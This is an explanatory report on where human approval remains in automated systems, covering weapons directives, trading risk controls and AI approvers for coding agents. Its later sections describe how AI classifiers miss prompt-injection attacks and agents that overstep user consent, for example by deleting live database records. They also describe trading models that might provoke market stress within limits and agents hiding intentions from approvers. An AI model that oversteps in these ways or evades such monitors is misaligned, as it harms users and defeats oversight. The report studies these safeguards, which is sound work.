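### What the Pentagon's rule requires

The main US policy on such weapons, the 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An Army Times report on a congressional hearing in September 2026 describes the requirement as current.

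The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander who switches a Patriot battery to automatic during a missile attack is exercising judgment over the use of force, and can argue that this level of judgment is appropriate because nobody could decide faster. A commander could use the same words to defend leaving the battery in automatic after the attack, as the Army did after 1991. The directive would constrain commanders more if it specified what evidence justifies each setting and when the setting must lapse.

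Hawley's experience gives some reason to doubt vague requirements. A rule of "positive human control" had long applied to air-defence systems, but he says nobody clearly defined it and it had little effect. Officials counted it as met if someone was sitting at the console. He also cites an older, more specific US statute, which barred federal agencies from developing strategic defences that could fire at missiles early in their flight "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". If it still applies, it would bear directly on Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors. But even that wording leaves room to argue that one decision to switch on the system covers every shot that follows.

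### Strike targeting, where the attacker sets the pace

A missile defender has to decide before the incoming missile arrives. An attacker striking a building can usually spend another hour checking the target if it is willing to wait. It may have less time if the target is a mobile launcher that could drive away, or if the attack depends on surprise. But much of the time pressure in attacks comes from a decision to hit many targets quickly.

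If an AI system proposes more targets than analysts can check, the commander has the same choices as a company with too many plans to read, and can decide to attack fewer targets. A ship's crew facing four missiles can't choose to deal with only some of them.

American policy favours speed. Army Times notes that the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy sought "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it), and that its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force. Tucker (2026) describes an agentic-AI tool that aims to give US commanders new target options "within seconds". Faster suggestions needn't shorten review, and the time saved on drafting could go into it, provided commanders don't use that time to plan more strikes.

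Witnesses at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's September hearing were concerned mostly with weapons whose use a person still approves. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She questioned whether someone supervising several systems can recognise a wrong recommendation in time. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told lawmakers. This testimony from advocates and scholars does not measure how often approvers miss errors, but it agrees with what the Vincennes investigation found about people approving actions based on someone else's reading of the data.

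Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned against blaming AI for every failure. If commanders have decided that a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, he said, the software works within limits that people set. He also pointed out that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in satellite images, so it could also be used to slow a strike when something looks wrong.

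The hearing opened with the case of Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, who in 2004 came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had very little time, but he could see the men himself and had the authority to stop. The Vincennes's headquarters also had authority, but it was miles away and knew only what the ship had reported.

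On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had once been inside the base's perimeter but was walled off some time between 2013 and 2016, and it had its own website. US military investigators said American forces had probably carried out the strike.

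More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including its Maven Smart System, had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon had not released its findings by the time of the hearing, so AI's role in the strike, if any, was still unknown. But the school was a fixed target, and a reviewer could have found its website in a few minutes.

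## How did automated risk limits replace human approval of trades?

Air-defence crews usually kept at least a veto over each shot, but in securities trading nobody approves most individual orders any more. Software checks each order against limits that people set in advance and sends it to the exchange unless it breaks one.

### From the telephone to the pre-trade control

Until the late twentieth century, an investor who wanted shares usually telephoned a broker, a firm with the right to trade on an exchange. The broker wrote down the order and passed it to a colleague on the exchange floor, who found a seller. Any of these people could question an order for a million shares from a client who normally bought a hundred.

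Electronic trading took human approvers out of the process. By 2010, a client's program could send more than 1,000 orders a second, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. If each order took a clerk 10 seconds to check, keeping up with 1,000 orders a second would take 10,000 clerks.

Brokers instead use pre-trade controls, software that examines each order just before it leaves for the exchange. The usual checks are simple comparisons:

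- Price: is the order close to the current market price?
- Size: is the number of shares, or their value, below a maximum?
- Credit or capital: if this order goes through, will the client or the firm have more money at risk than its limit allows?
- Repetition: is this a duplicate, or is the program sending orders faster than a set rate?

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives the example of someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 and types in 2 shares at $2,000. The total value is the same, so a limit on value would miss the mistake, but a price check would catch it. Software can run such checks in millionths of a second. Many firms also have a kill switch, which cancels their open orders and blocks new ones.

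Exchanges also have circuit breakers, which halt trading for everyone when prices move too far. In the United States, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 share index since the previous day's close normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall stops it again, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. Individual shares have their own price bands, which US markets introduced after 6 May 2010, when the market fell more than 5 percent in minutes and soon recovered. A halt gives people time to find out what is happening and withdraw orders they no longer want. But it comes after prices have moved, while a pre-trade control can stop an order before it affects prices.

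### Naked access

Some fast-trading clients didn't want to wait even for their broker's software. Under an arrangement called sponsored access, a client sent orders to the exchange under the broker's identification code without passing them through the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked" access if nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The broker was legally responsible for every order under its code, but it might not know what the client was trading. Some brokers relied on the client's assurance that it had its own controls.

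Naked access was common, but nobody had measured it well. The SEC quotes an estimate by Aite Group, a consultancy, that it made up 38 percent of daily US share trading. Lime Brokerage, which wrote to the SEC in support of stronger controls, put the share between 10 and 38 percent.

To show the danger, the SEC imagined a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A small broker couldn't pay for that many shares, so some of the loss would fall on the firms it traded with. An automatic limit of $10 million would have stopped the same program in under two seconds. On 30 September 2008, a flood of erroneous orders from one firm had already briefly pushed Google's share price down by 93 percent.

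Some brokers refused to offer naked access because of the risk. The SEC warned that, without a rule, "competitive and economic pressures" could force them to offer it anyway. Brokers face the same pressure as the firms in the two-firm game, because clients whose profit depends on reaching the exchange first will move to whichever broker adds the least delay.

### A rule for every broker

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, and most of it took effect in July 2011. Every broker with direct access to an exchange must now apply automated checks before orders go out, whether it is trading for clients or itself. The checks must reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits, have unreasonable prices or sizes, or look like duplicates.

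Other parts of the rule make these checks harder to evade. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the financial limits, so a client can't loosen its own. The broker must count orders toward those limits when it sends them, not when they are filled, because thousands of open orders could be filled at once. It may count orders that are unlikely to be filled at less than full value if it has a reasonable model for doing so. At least once a year, the broker must review its controls and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

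Small trading firms objected that the extra delay would make their strategies worthless. The SEC accepted that the rule would slow orders, might reduce trading, and could hurt smaller brokers, but decided that the benefits justified these drawbacks. It also pointed out that the ban on naked access applied to every broker. A client would therefore gain much less by moving to another one.

The SEC also wanted one standard for all markets, because a rule at one exchange gives firms a reason to send orders to another. In January 2010 it had approved a rule that required similar controls at Nasdaq, one of the large exchanges.

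The SEC estimated that compliance would cost brokers an average of about $83,000 each to set up and $82,000 a year to maintain. Three firms that commented on the technology alone gave much higher figures, from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. The SEC's average is low partly because the agency expected most brokers to need only small changes.

The case supports the claim that competition can remove a useful check, but most brokers hadn't dropped theirs. The pressure to do so was strongest among brokers serving the fastest traders. Naked access removed a software filter rather than human review, because people had already stopped approving these orders. The SEC's market access rule restored the filter and left people to set its limits. A rule requiring a person to approve every order would have ended high-speed trading, so the SEC could hardly have adopted one at a similar cost. The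 market access rule was affordable because software can compare an order with a limit almost instantly.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A year after the rule took effect, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that the required controls should have contained. The SEC describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

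Knight had a program called SMARS that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter used to stop Power Peg when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a setting, or flag, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old function, but a technician did not copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

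On the morning of 1 August, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

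The SEC's order gives only totals for the episode. Over the 45 minutes, Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $150 million a minute, and the final loss averages out to roughly $10 million a minute. The true pace was probably uneven, and some of the loss may have come later, as Knight got rid of the shares.

Knight's staff had several chances to stop the loss sooner. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average pace, the faulty server would have passed that limit in less than a second, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The screen staff used to watch positions didn't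 show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Technicians then tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the disaster. It also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and no firm-wide limit that automatically stopped trading. Knight did check orders, but only before they reached SMARS, when there were just 212 normal customer orders and nothing to reject. One of Knight's trading groups had a system that automatically shut down some of its strategies when losses exceeded a limit.

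Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they met the new rule. The staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS failed. A few months later, in October, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. The firm fixed that problem but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

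Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was small compared with the firm's $460 million loss. The risk of such a loss already gave Knight a strong reason to install these controls, but that wasn't enough to make it look for mistakes.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares, but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion across 349 companies.

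The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) investigated. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a missing data feed had made the mistake harder to spot. Without a price, the software multiplied the number of units by minus one, so the field the trader checked showed minus 58 million. The trader was expecting 58 million and continued. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

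The order system then displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 visible. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) records that 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft warnings, and the window let the trader either override them or cancel everything. The trader overrode them without scrolling through the list, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed about $196 billion, still more than 3,000 times the intended sale.

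Several automated controls stopped most of the basket at different points:

| What happened | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped orders at entry | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system didn't accept them | 7 | $7bn |
| Controls suspended orders after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
| No control suspended them | 42 | $24.6bn |

The trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, so Citigroup had sold only $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after submitting it. This was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A European share index fell just over 4 percent within the first five minutes of selling, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

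Only the hard blocks stopped any of the basket, and they stopped more than half of it. They applied to each company's shares separately, with a limit of $2 billion per order, about 34 times the value of the whole intended basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on a basket's total value since 2013, but its London desk did not. The FCA found that such a block would have cancelled the entire order. London had only a soft warning for baskets above $100 million, and because of the missing data it showed a message that the system couldn't find the total value. According to the PRA, this warning was also at the bottom of the list.

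Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended selling in a company's shares when their price moved too far from where it had been when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing wildly, the bank raised the control's threshold from 5 to 15 percent. It didn't lower the threshold again, and nobody reviewed the change until after the accident.

The people monitoring for such problems didn't stop it. The team monitoring Citigroup's own trading desks was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about very large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices that controls had suspended orders. That team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. The trader had found the mistake because a risk screen showed a negative position of $800 million, growing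 fast, when it should have shown a positive one of about $1.1 billion.

The two regulators fined Citigroup about £61.6 million in total. The PRA said it had repeatedly given the firm feedback about its poor trading controls before the accident. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the PRA on the case, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading. Within two weeks of the accident, Citigroup had added a $4 billion hard block on London baskets and cut the limit for a single company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million. A mistaken $3 billion basket could still pass the new basket limit, though the single-company limit might stop some of its orders.

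### What people still do

Both accidents started with a human error and grew because people had neglected the work that automated trading leaves to them. People still have to choose the limits, and a limit that is too high may never stop a trade. The SEC expects brokers to base a client's credit limit on its business, finances and trading patterns, and to keep checking that the limit is still appropriate. At Citigroup, one temporary change to a limit lasted more than two years.

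People also test the trading programs. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time. Following an order through all of them could have shown what happened when the price feed failed. Staff also watch the trading as it happens, and someone needs the authority to stop it. Knight's staff saw the position growing within minutes, but nobody had told them when to disconnect.

The European Union's equivalent of the market access rule is Article 17 of its securities law MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018. The detailed regulation under it requires firms that use trading algorithms to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. Firms must also have a kill function that can cancel all their open orders, and alerts within five seconds of the triggering event. After a strategy has repeated its trades a set number of times, the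 system must shut down until a designated person restarts it. Such a limit inside Knight's SMARS might have stopped Power Peg early.

The EU regulation also lets a firm send an order that a control has blocked, but only in exceptional cases, after its risk staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. So human approval remains, but only for the few orders that software has stopped. At Citigroup, the person who had made the mistake could dismiss the soft warnings without anyone else's approval.

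### Which lessons apply to AI plans?

Automated limits work well for trades because every order has a size and a price, and the price can be compared with the current market price. Some actions of AI agents can be measured in a similar way, so a company can limit how much an agent spends, how many e-mails it sends or how many files it deletes. If an agent's payments are limited to $1,000 a day, the company can't lose more than that through them each day, even if nobody reads the agent's plans.

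But most plans have consequences that no such number captures. A spending limit would let the same agent accept a ten-year contract that requires no payment today. A plan to reorganise a hospital's appointments has no market price for software to check it against. Even in trading, limits catch orders that are too large or badly priced but miss other mistakes, such as an order for the wrong company's shares at a normal size and price.

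Mistaken trades are also easier to undo than many other actions. Knight and Citigroup could trade back out of theirs at a loss, which was about 7 percent of the value of Knight's unwanted positions and about 3 percent of what Citigroup sold by mistake. A limit that allows a few mistakes before it stops a program is therefore reasonable for share trading, but much less so for actions that nobody can reverse, such as leaking a medical record.

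The lesson about where to place checks does carry over to AI agents. Knight checked customers' orders before they entered the program that went wrong. Approving an agent's plan leaves a similar gap, because the agent can then depart from the plan or repeat a step thousands of times. A limit at the point where the agent acts, controlled by someone other than the agent, can catch some of those failures even if a person has already read the plan. The limit should also apply to the combined total of the agent's actions, as the market access rule requires for trading, because many actions that are each within the limit could together do great damage.

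Limits may also work less well against an AI system that pursues profit in ways its owners didn't foresee. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress increases their profits, and might act to make such stress more likely. A model could do this while keeping every order within its limits, so regulators would have to look for patterns across many orders and firms. They can do that because exchanges record all their trades in one place. AI agents that book travel, write software or negotiate contracts act through thousands of separate services, so nobody has a comparable record of what they do, or a circuit breaker that could pause them all.

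## Can a second AI system take over the approval?

A fixed limit can stop an AI agent from spending too much, but it can't determine whether the user wanted a particular folder deleted. A language model can at least attempt that judgment by comparing the user's request with what the agent is about to do. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer coding agents with this kind of automated approver, called auto mode and Auto-review respectively. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

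### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in auto mode the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder unchecked, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can review the edits later. Commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that only decides whether to allow or block an action.

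The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the tool results because a web page or file may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included this material in a test, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

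Each decision starts with a quick yes-or-no check, which Anthropic instructs to block when in doubt. If the check flags the action, the model reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

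Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own absolute prohibitions. In other cases the classifier compares the action with the user's request. In one example from Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

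### How Auto-review works

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands, but can't reach the internet. It has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox. In Auto-review mode, a separate AI agent answers the request. The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effects, and it approves an action that looks risky if the user explicitly asked for it. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and after repeated refusals the system stops the session.

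*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

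OpenAI separates the reviewer from the main agent because it optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval request as an obstacle. The reviewer only decides whether an action should go ahead. OpenAI also says a separate reviewer is easier to test, monitor and improve.

Both approvers check whether an action is dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised, so neither replaces a person who reads a plan and considers whether it is a good idea. If an agent plans to build the wrong feature using safe commands, either approver should let it continue.

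### What the companies measured

Both companies tested their approvers on actions that they knew to be dangerous:

| Test | Share the approver missed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: 1,053 dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | 11% |
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of its agent going too far | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| OpenAI: invented cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
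| OpenAI: invented attacks that plant instructions for the agent | 0.7% |

The 11 percent comes from the experiment in which auto mode blocked 89 percent of the planted commands and the human testers blocked 13.6 percent. The 17 percent is more relevant to everyday use because it concerns the agent's own mistakes, but it comes from an earlier version and a small sample (about 9 misses in 52), so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. OpenAI's 0.7 percent covers only some kinds of attack. Across all the kinds it tested, the figure was 9.8 percent, though OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to matter.

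The approvers seldom block harmless actions in ordinary use. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 such actions in a long session has about a 55 percent chance of at least one wrong block. But a wrong block usually leads only to a retry.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting records from a live database.

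This comparison is weaker than it looks, because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones. At Anthropic's rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flagged each kind, so the bias could also run the other way. Users at the time also chose auto mode themselves, and may have used it for different work.

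A model also graded the harm, and Anthropic doesn't say which one. If it was similar to the classifier, it may have missed the same harms, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) used Claude 5.5 models to grade reviews by other Claude 5.5 models, and acknowledges that AI evaluators can favour outputs like their own.

Anthropic also paid for some outside testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with invented attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents with planted instructions. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded against Claude models without it, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Simon Willison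 (2026), a programmer who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents that year, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

### What independent researchers found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computer that also runs similar jobs belonging to other people. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 81 percent, and blocked about 20 percent of the safe ones. Many of the misses were file edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never checks. Among the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70 percent of the unsafe ones and blocked 32 percent of the safe ones.

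Ji and colleagues say their 81 percent isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because they chose hard cases and Anthropic has since changed auto mode. But both results point to the same weakness. Anthropic found that in most of the cases its classifier missed, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. People approving their own agent's actions have an advantage here, because they know which task they meant.

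*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a different weakness of the classifier, which, like a person asked to approve a setup script, may be unable to tell from a command's text what the command will do. In one set of 682 coding tasks, an agent caused harm in 19.7 percent of tasks without an approver and 14.8 percent with auto mode. In 102 tasks where a tool also damaged a file that the user hadn't mentioned, the figures were 71.6 and 62.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. These results describe auto mode's design more than the product people use, because Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on an OpenAI model.

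Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives the approver a report of what changed. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. This reduced harm to 6.7 percent in the first set of tasks and 7.8 percent in the second. Without the report, the same approver model let harm through in 17.6 percent of the second set, even though it wrongly blocked 61.8 percent of a matching set of harmless tasks. With the report, it wrongly blocked 1 percent. Wu and colleagues also designed the second set of tasks, so other researchers should repeat the comparison.

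Trying an action out first works for changes to files, which a computer can copy and restore. It doesn't work for a payment or an e-mail, where the approver has to predict the effect.

Automated approval is so cheap that even a poor approver can be worth having. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Caper's approver cost one to two cents per task and typically took about 3 seconds per decision. In the break-even example, where a plan has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100,000 loss, an approver that caught only 19 percent of harmful plans would save $190 a plan on average. It is harder to decide whether to remove a person who might catch some of the other 81 percent.

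### When two checkers make the same mistakes

A second checker helps only if it catches harmful plans that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 10 percent of harmful plans. If their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of harmful plans get past both. But if the second checker misses half of the plans that the first one misses, 5 percent get past both.

The correlation between their mistakes measures this overlap, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. If each checker misses a share m and the correlation is r, the share that both miss is

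m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 10 percent, r would have to be about 0.44 for both to miss 5 percent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of this kind in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Applying these figures to two checkers that each miss 10 percent gives a rough idea of what is at stake:

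| Correlation of mistakes | Harmful plans that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 (human forecasters) | 1.9% to 3.7% |
| 0.77 (the three AI models) | 7.9% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.77, the second checker adds very little. This is only an illustration, because a wrong forecast isn't the same as a missed danger, and nobody has published such a correlation for an agent and its approver.

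*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed only about 2 percentage points more often. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. Using another company's model as the approver may therefore help less than it seems, and could help even less as models improve.

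Kim and colleagues also had some models grade the others' answers, which is close to what an approver does. A grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. It also underrated more accurate models, since it couldn't recognise a correct answer to a question it got wrong. A company that uses a small, cheap model to check a stronger agent should therefore expect the checker to reject some good work.

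Some evidence suggests that agents and approvers go wrong in similar situations. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), removing a declaration of consent from otherwise matching tasks raised Claude Code's rate of overstepping from 0 to 17.1 percent. Auto mode's classifier also does badly when it is unclear what the user has permitted. An unclear request could therefore make the agent more likely to propose something harmful and the approver more likely to allow it.

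Humans and AI models can also make overlapping mistakes. Of the 116 planted commands that auto mode let through in Anthropic's experiment, the human testers refused only 6, about 5 percent, compared with 13.6 percent of all the commands. Adding the human refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share caught from 89 to 89.6 percent. Some of the commands may have been hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

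### AI reviewers of finished code

Many software teams also use AI to review finished code. The company that doubled its output did this for most of its pull requests. These tools often only comment, and a person makes the final decision.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied pull requests in open-source projects that use AI-written code. People merged 45 percent of the 281 that only AI tools had commented on, compared with 68 percent of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. The researchers also examined 98 of the AI-reviewed pull requests that people closed without merging, and found that in 59 of them, fewer than a third of the AI's comments raised a significant problem. They judged significance mainly by keywords.

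Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that poor comments contribute to abandonment, but their data can't show this. Maintainers, the people who run a project, may not bother to comment on changes they don't want. The study also didn't check whether comments were any better on changes that people did merge. It does show that a comment from an AI tool is a poor substitute for a maintainer's interest.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who started using GitHub's AI reviewer with 1,902 who didn't. Adopters then reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests, with 14 percent more comments on each. Changes submitted by people were merged slightly faster, but those submitted by automated accounts, most of which make routine updates, took longer. The maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, so some may have adopted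 it because they expected more work.

If that result holds up, adding an AI reviewer while leaving the decision to a human saves little labour. A company under pressure to cut review costs would save far more by letting the AI's verdict count as approval.

In the *LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026*, a survey of 377 software engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47 percent said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells separate AI code reviewers and so benefits if self-review looks risky.

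In the same survey, 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the 47 percent doesn't mean that nearly half of these organisations have removed people from review. But only 18 percent said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. If a team's human reviewers mostly check that the code runs, the agent that wrote it may be the only one looking for deeper problems.

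### When the separation is real

Using two AI models, or two copies of one model, doesn't guarantee an independent check of the plan. A model that reviews its own plan in the same conversation still has the goal and assumptions that produced it. A separate approver with a narrower job removes the pressure to finish the task, so auto mode and Auto-review are better than self-review in this respect.

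The approver also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. Headquarters approved the Vincennes's shot based on the ship's own mistaken report, and an approver that reads only the agent's summary is in a similar position. Auto mode avoids relying on the agent's account by withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier, but the classifier then has little evidence about what a command will do. Caper's approver has both the agent's account and a report that the agent didn't write.

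A company can test whether the approver makes different mistakes from the agent. It could collect harmful actions that its agent proposed, mix in others that people or unrelated models wrote, and compare how many of each the approver lets through. If the approver misses far more of the agent's own harmful actions, it shares the agent's blind spots. Tests that use only invented harmful actions, as in most of the companies' published results, can't reveal this.

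Someone also has to decide how strict the approver is. In Anthropic's early tests, the quick check alone missed 6.6 percent of cases of overstepping and blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Adding the longer check cut the wrong blocks to 0.4 percent but raised the misses to 17 percent. This may well be a sensible trade, since users who are constantly interrupted might switch off the checks. But a company that sells an agent has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, and Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests. Competition could therefore lead companies to make the approver less strict, which would weaken review even if they kept the approval step.

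After naked access, US regulators required brokers to control the financial limits on their clients' trades so that clients couldn't loosen them. An equivalent rule for AI agents would let someone who doesn't profit from the agent's speed decide how strict the approver is. Customers of both companies can adjust some of the rules, but each company trains the approver for its own agent and publishes most of the evidence about how well that approver works.

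An approver that is well separated from the agent may still not be enough if the agent is deliberately working against its users. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and isn't a safeguard against a model that strategically hides its intentions. If the approver is built from the same model as the agent, it might also share the agent's aims. Neither company claims that its approver can replace careful human review everywhere, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

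## Can people review only the high-risk plans?

A company that doesn't trust software to approve every plan can still use it to choose which plans people review. In this kind of triage, a program estimates each plan's risk, people review the plans above a threshold, and the others go ahead, perhaps after an automatic check. The company has to decide how many dangerous plans it will let through unread to reduce reviewers' work.

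### What a threshold costs

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published unusually detailed figures on this trade-off. Its Diff Risk Score (a diff is Meta's name for a pull request) estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious fault for users. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained a language model on past changes, including some that had caused such incidents. They then had it rank 181,052 later changes, 305 of which had caused incidents. Their results show how much extra reading it would take to come across each one:

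| Changes, ranked by the model | Number of changes | Incidents among them | Changes per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 9,053 | 80 | 113 |
| Next 5% | 9,053 | 49 | 185 |
| Next 40% | 72,421 | 141 | 514 |
| Safest half | 90,526 | 35 | 2,586 |

Flagging the riskiest tenth of changes covers 42 percent of the incidents, and flagging the riskiest half covers 88.5 percent. The safest half still contains 35 incidents, but reviewers would have to read more than 2,500 changes for each one they found. Even among the riskiest 5 percent, more than 99 percent of changes caused no incident, so bad changes would be so rare that a reviewer might stop expecting them.

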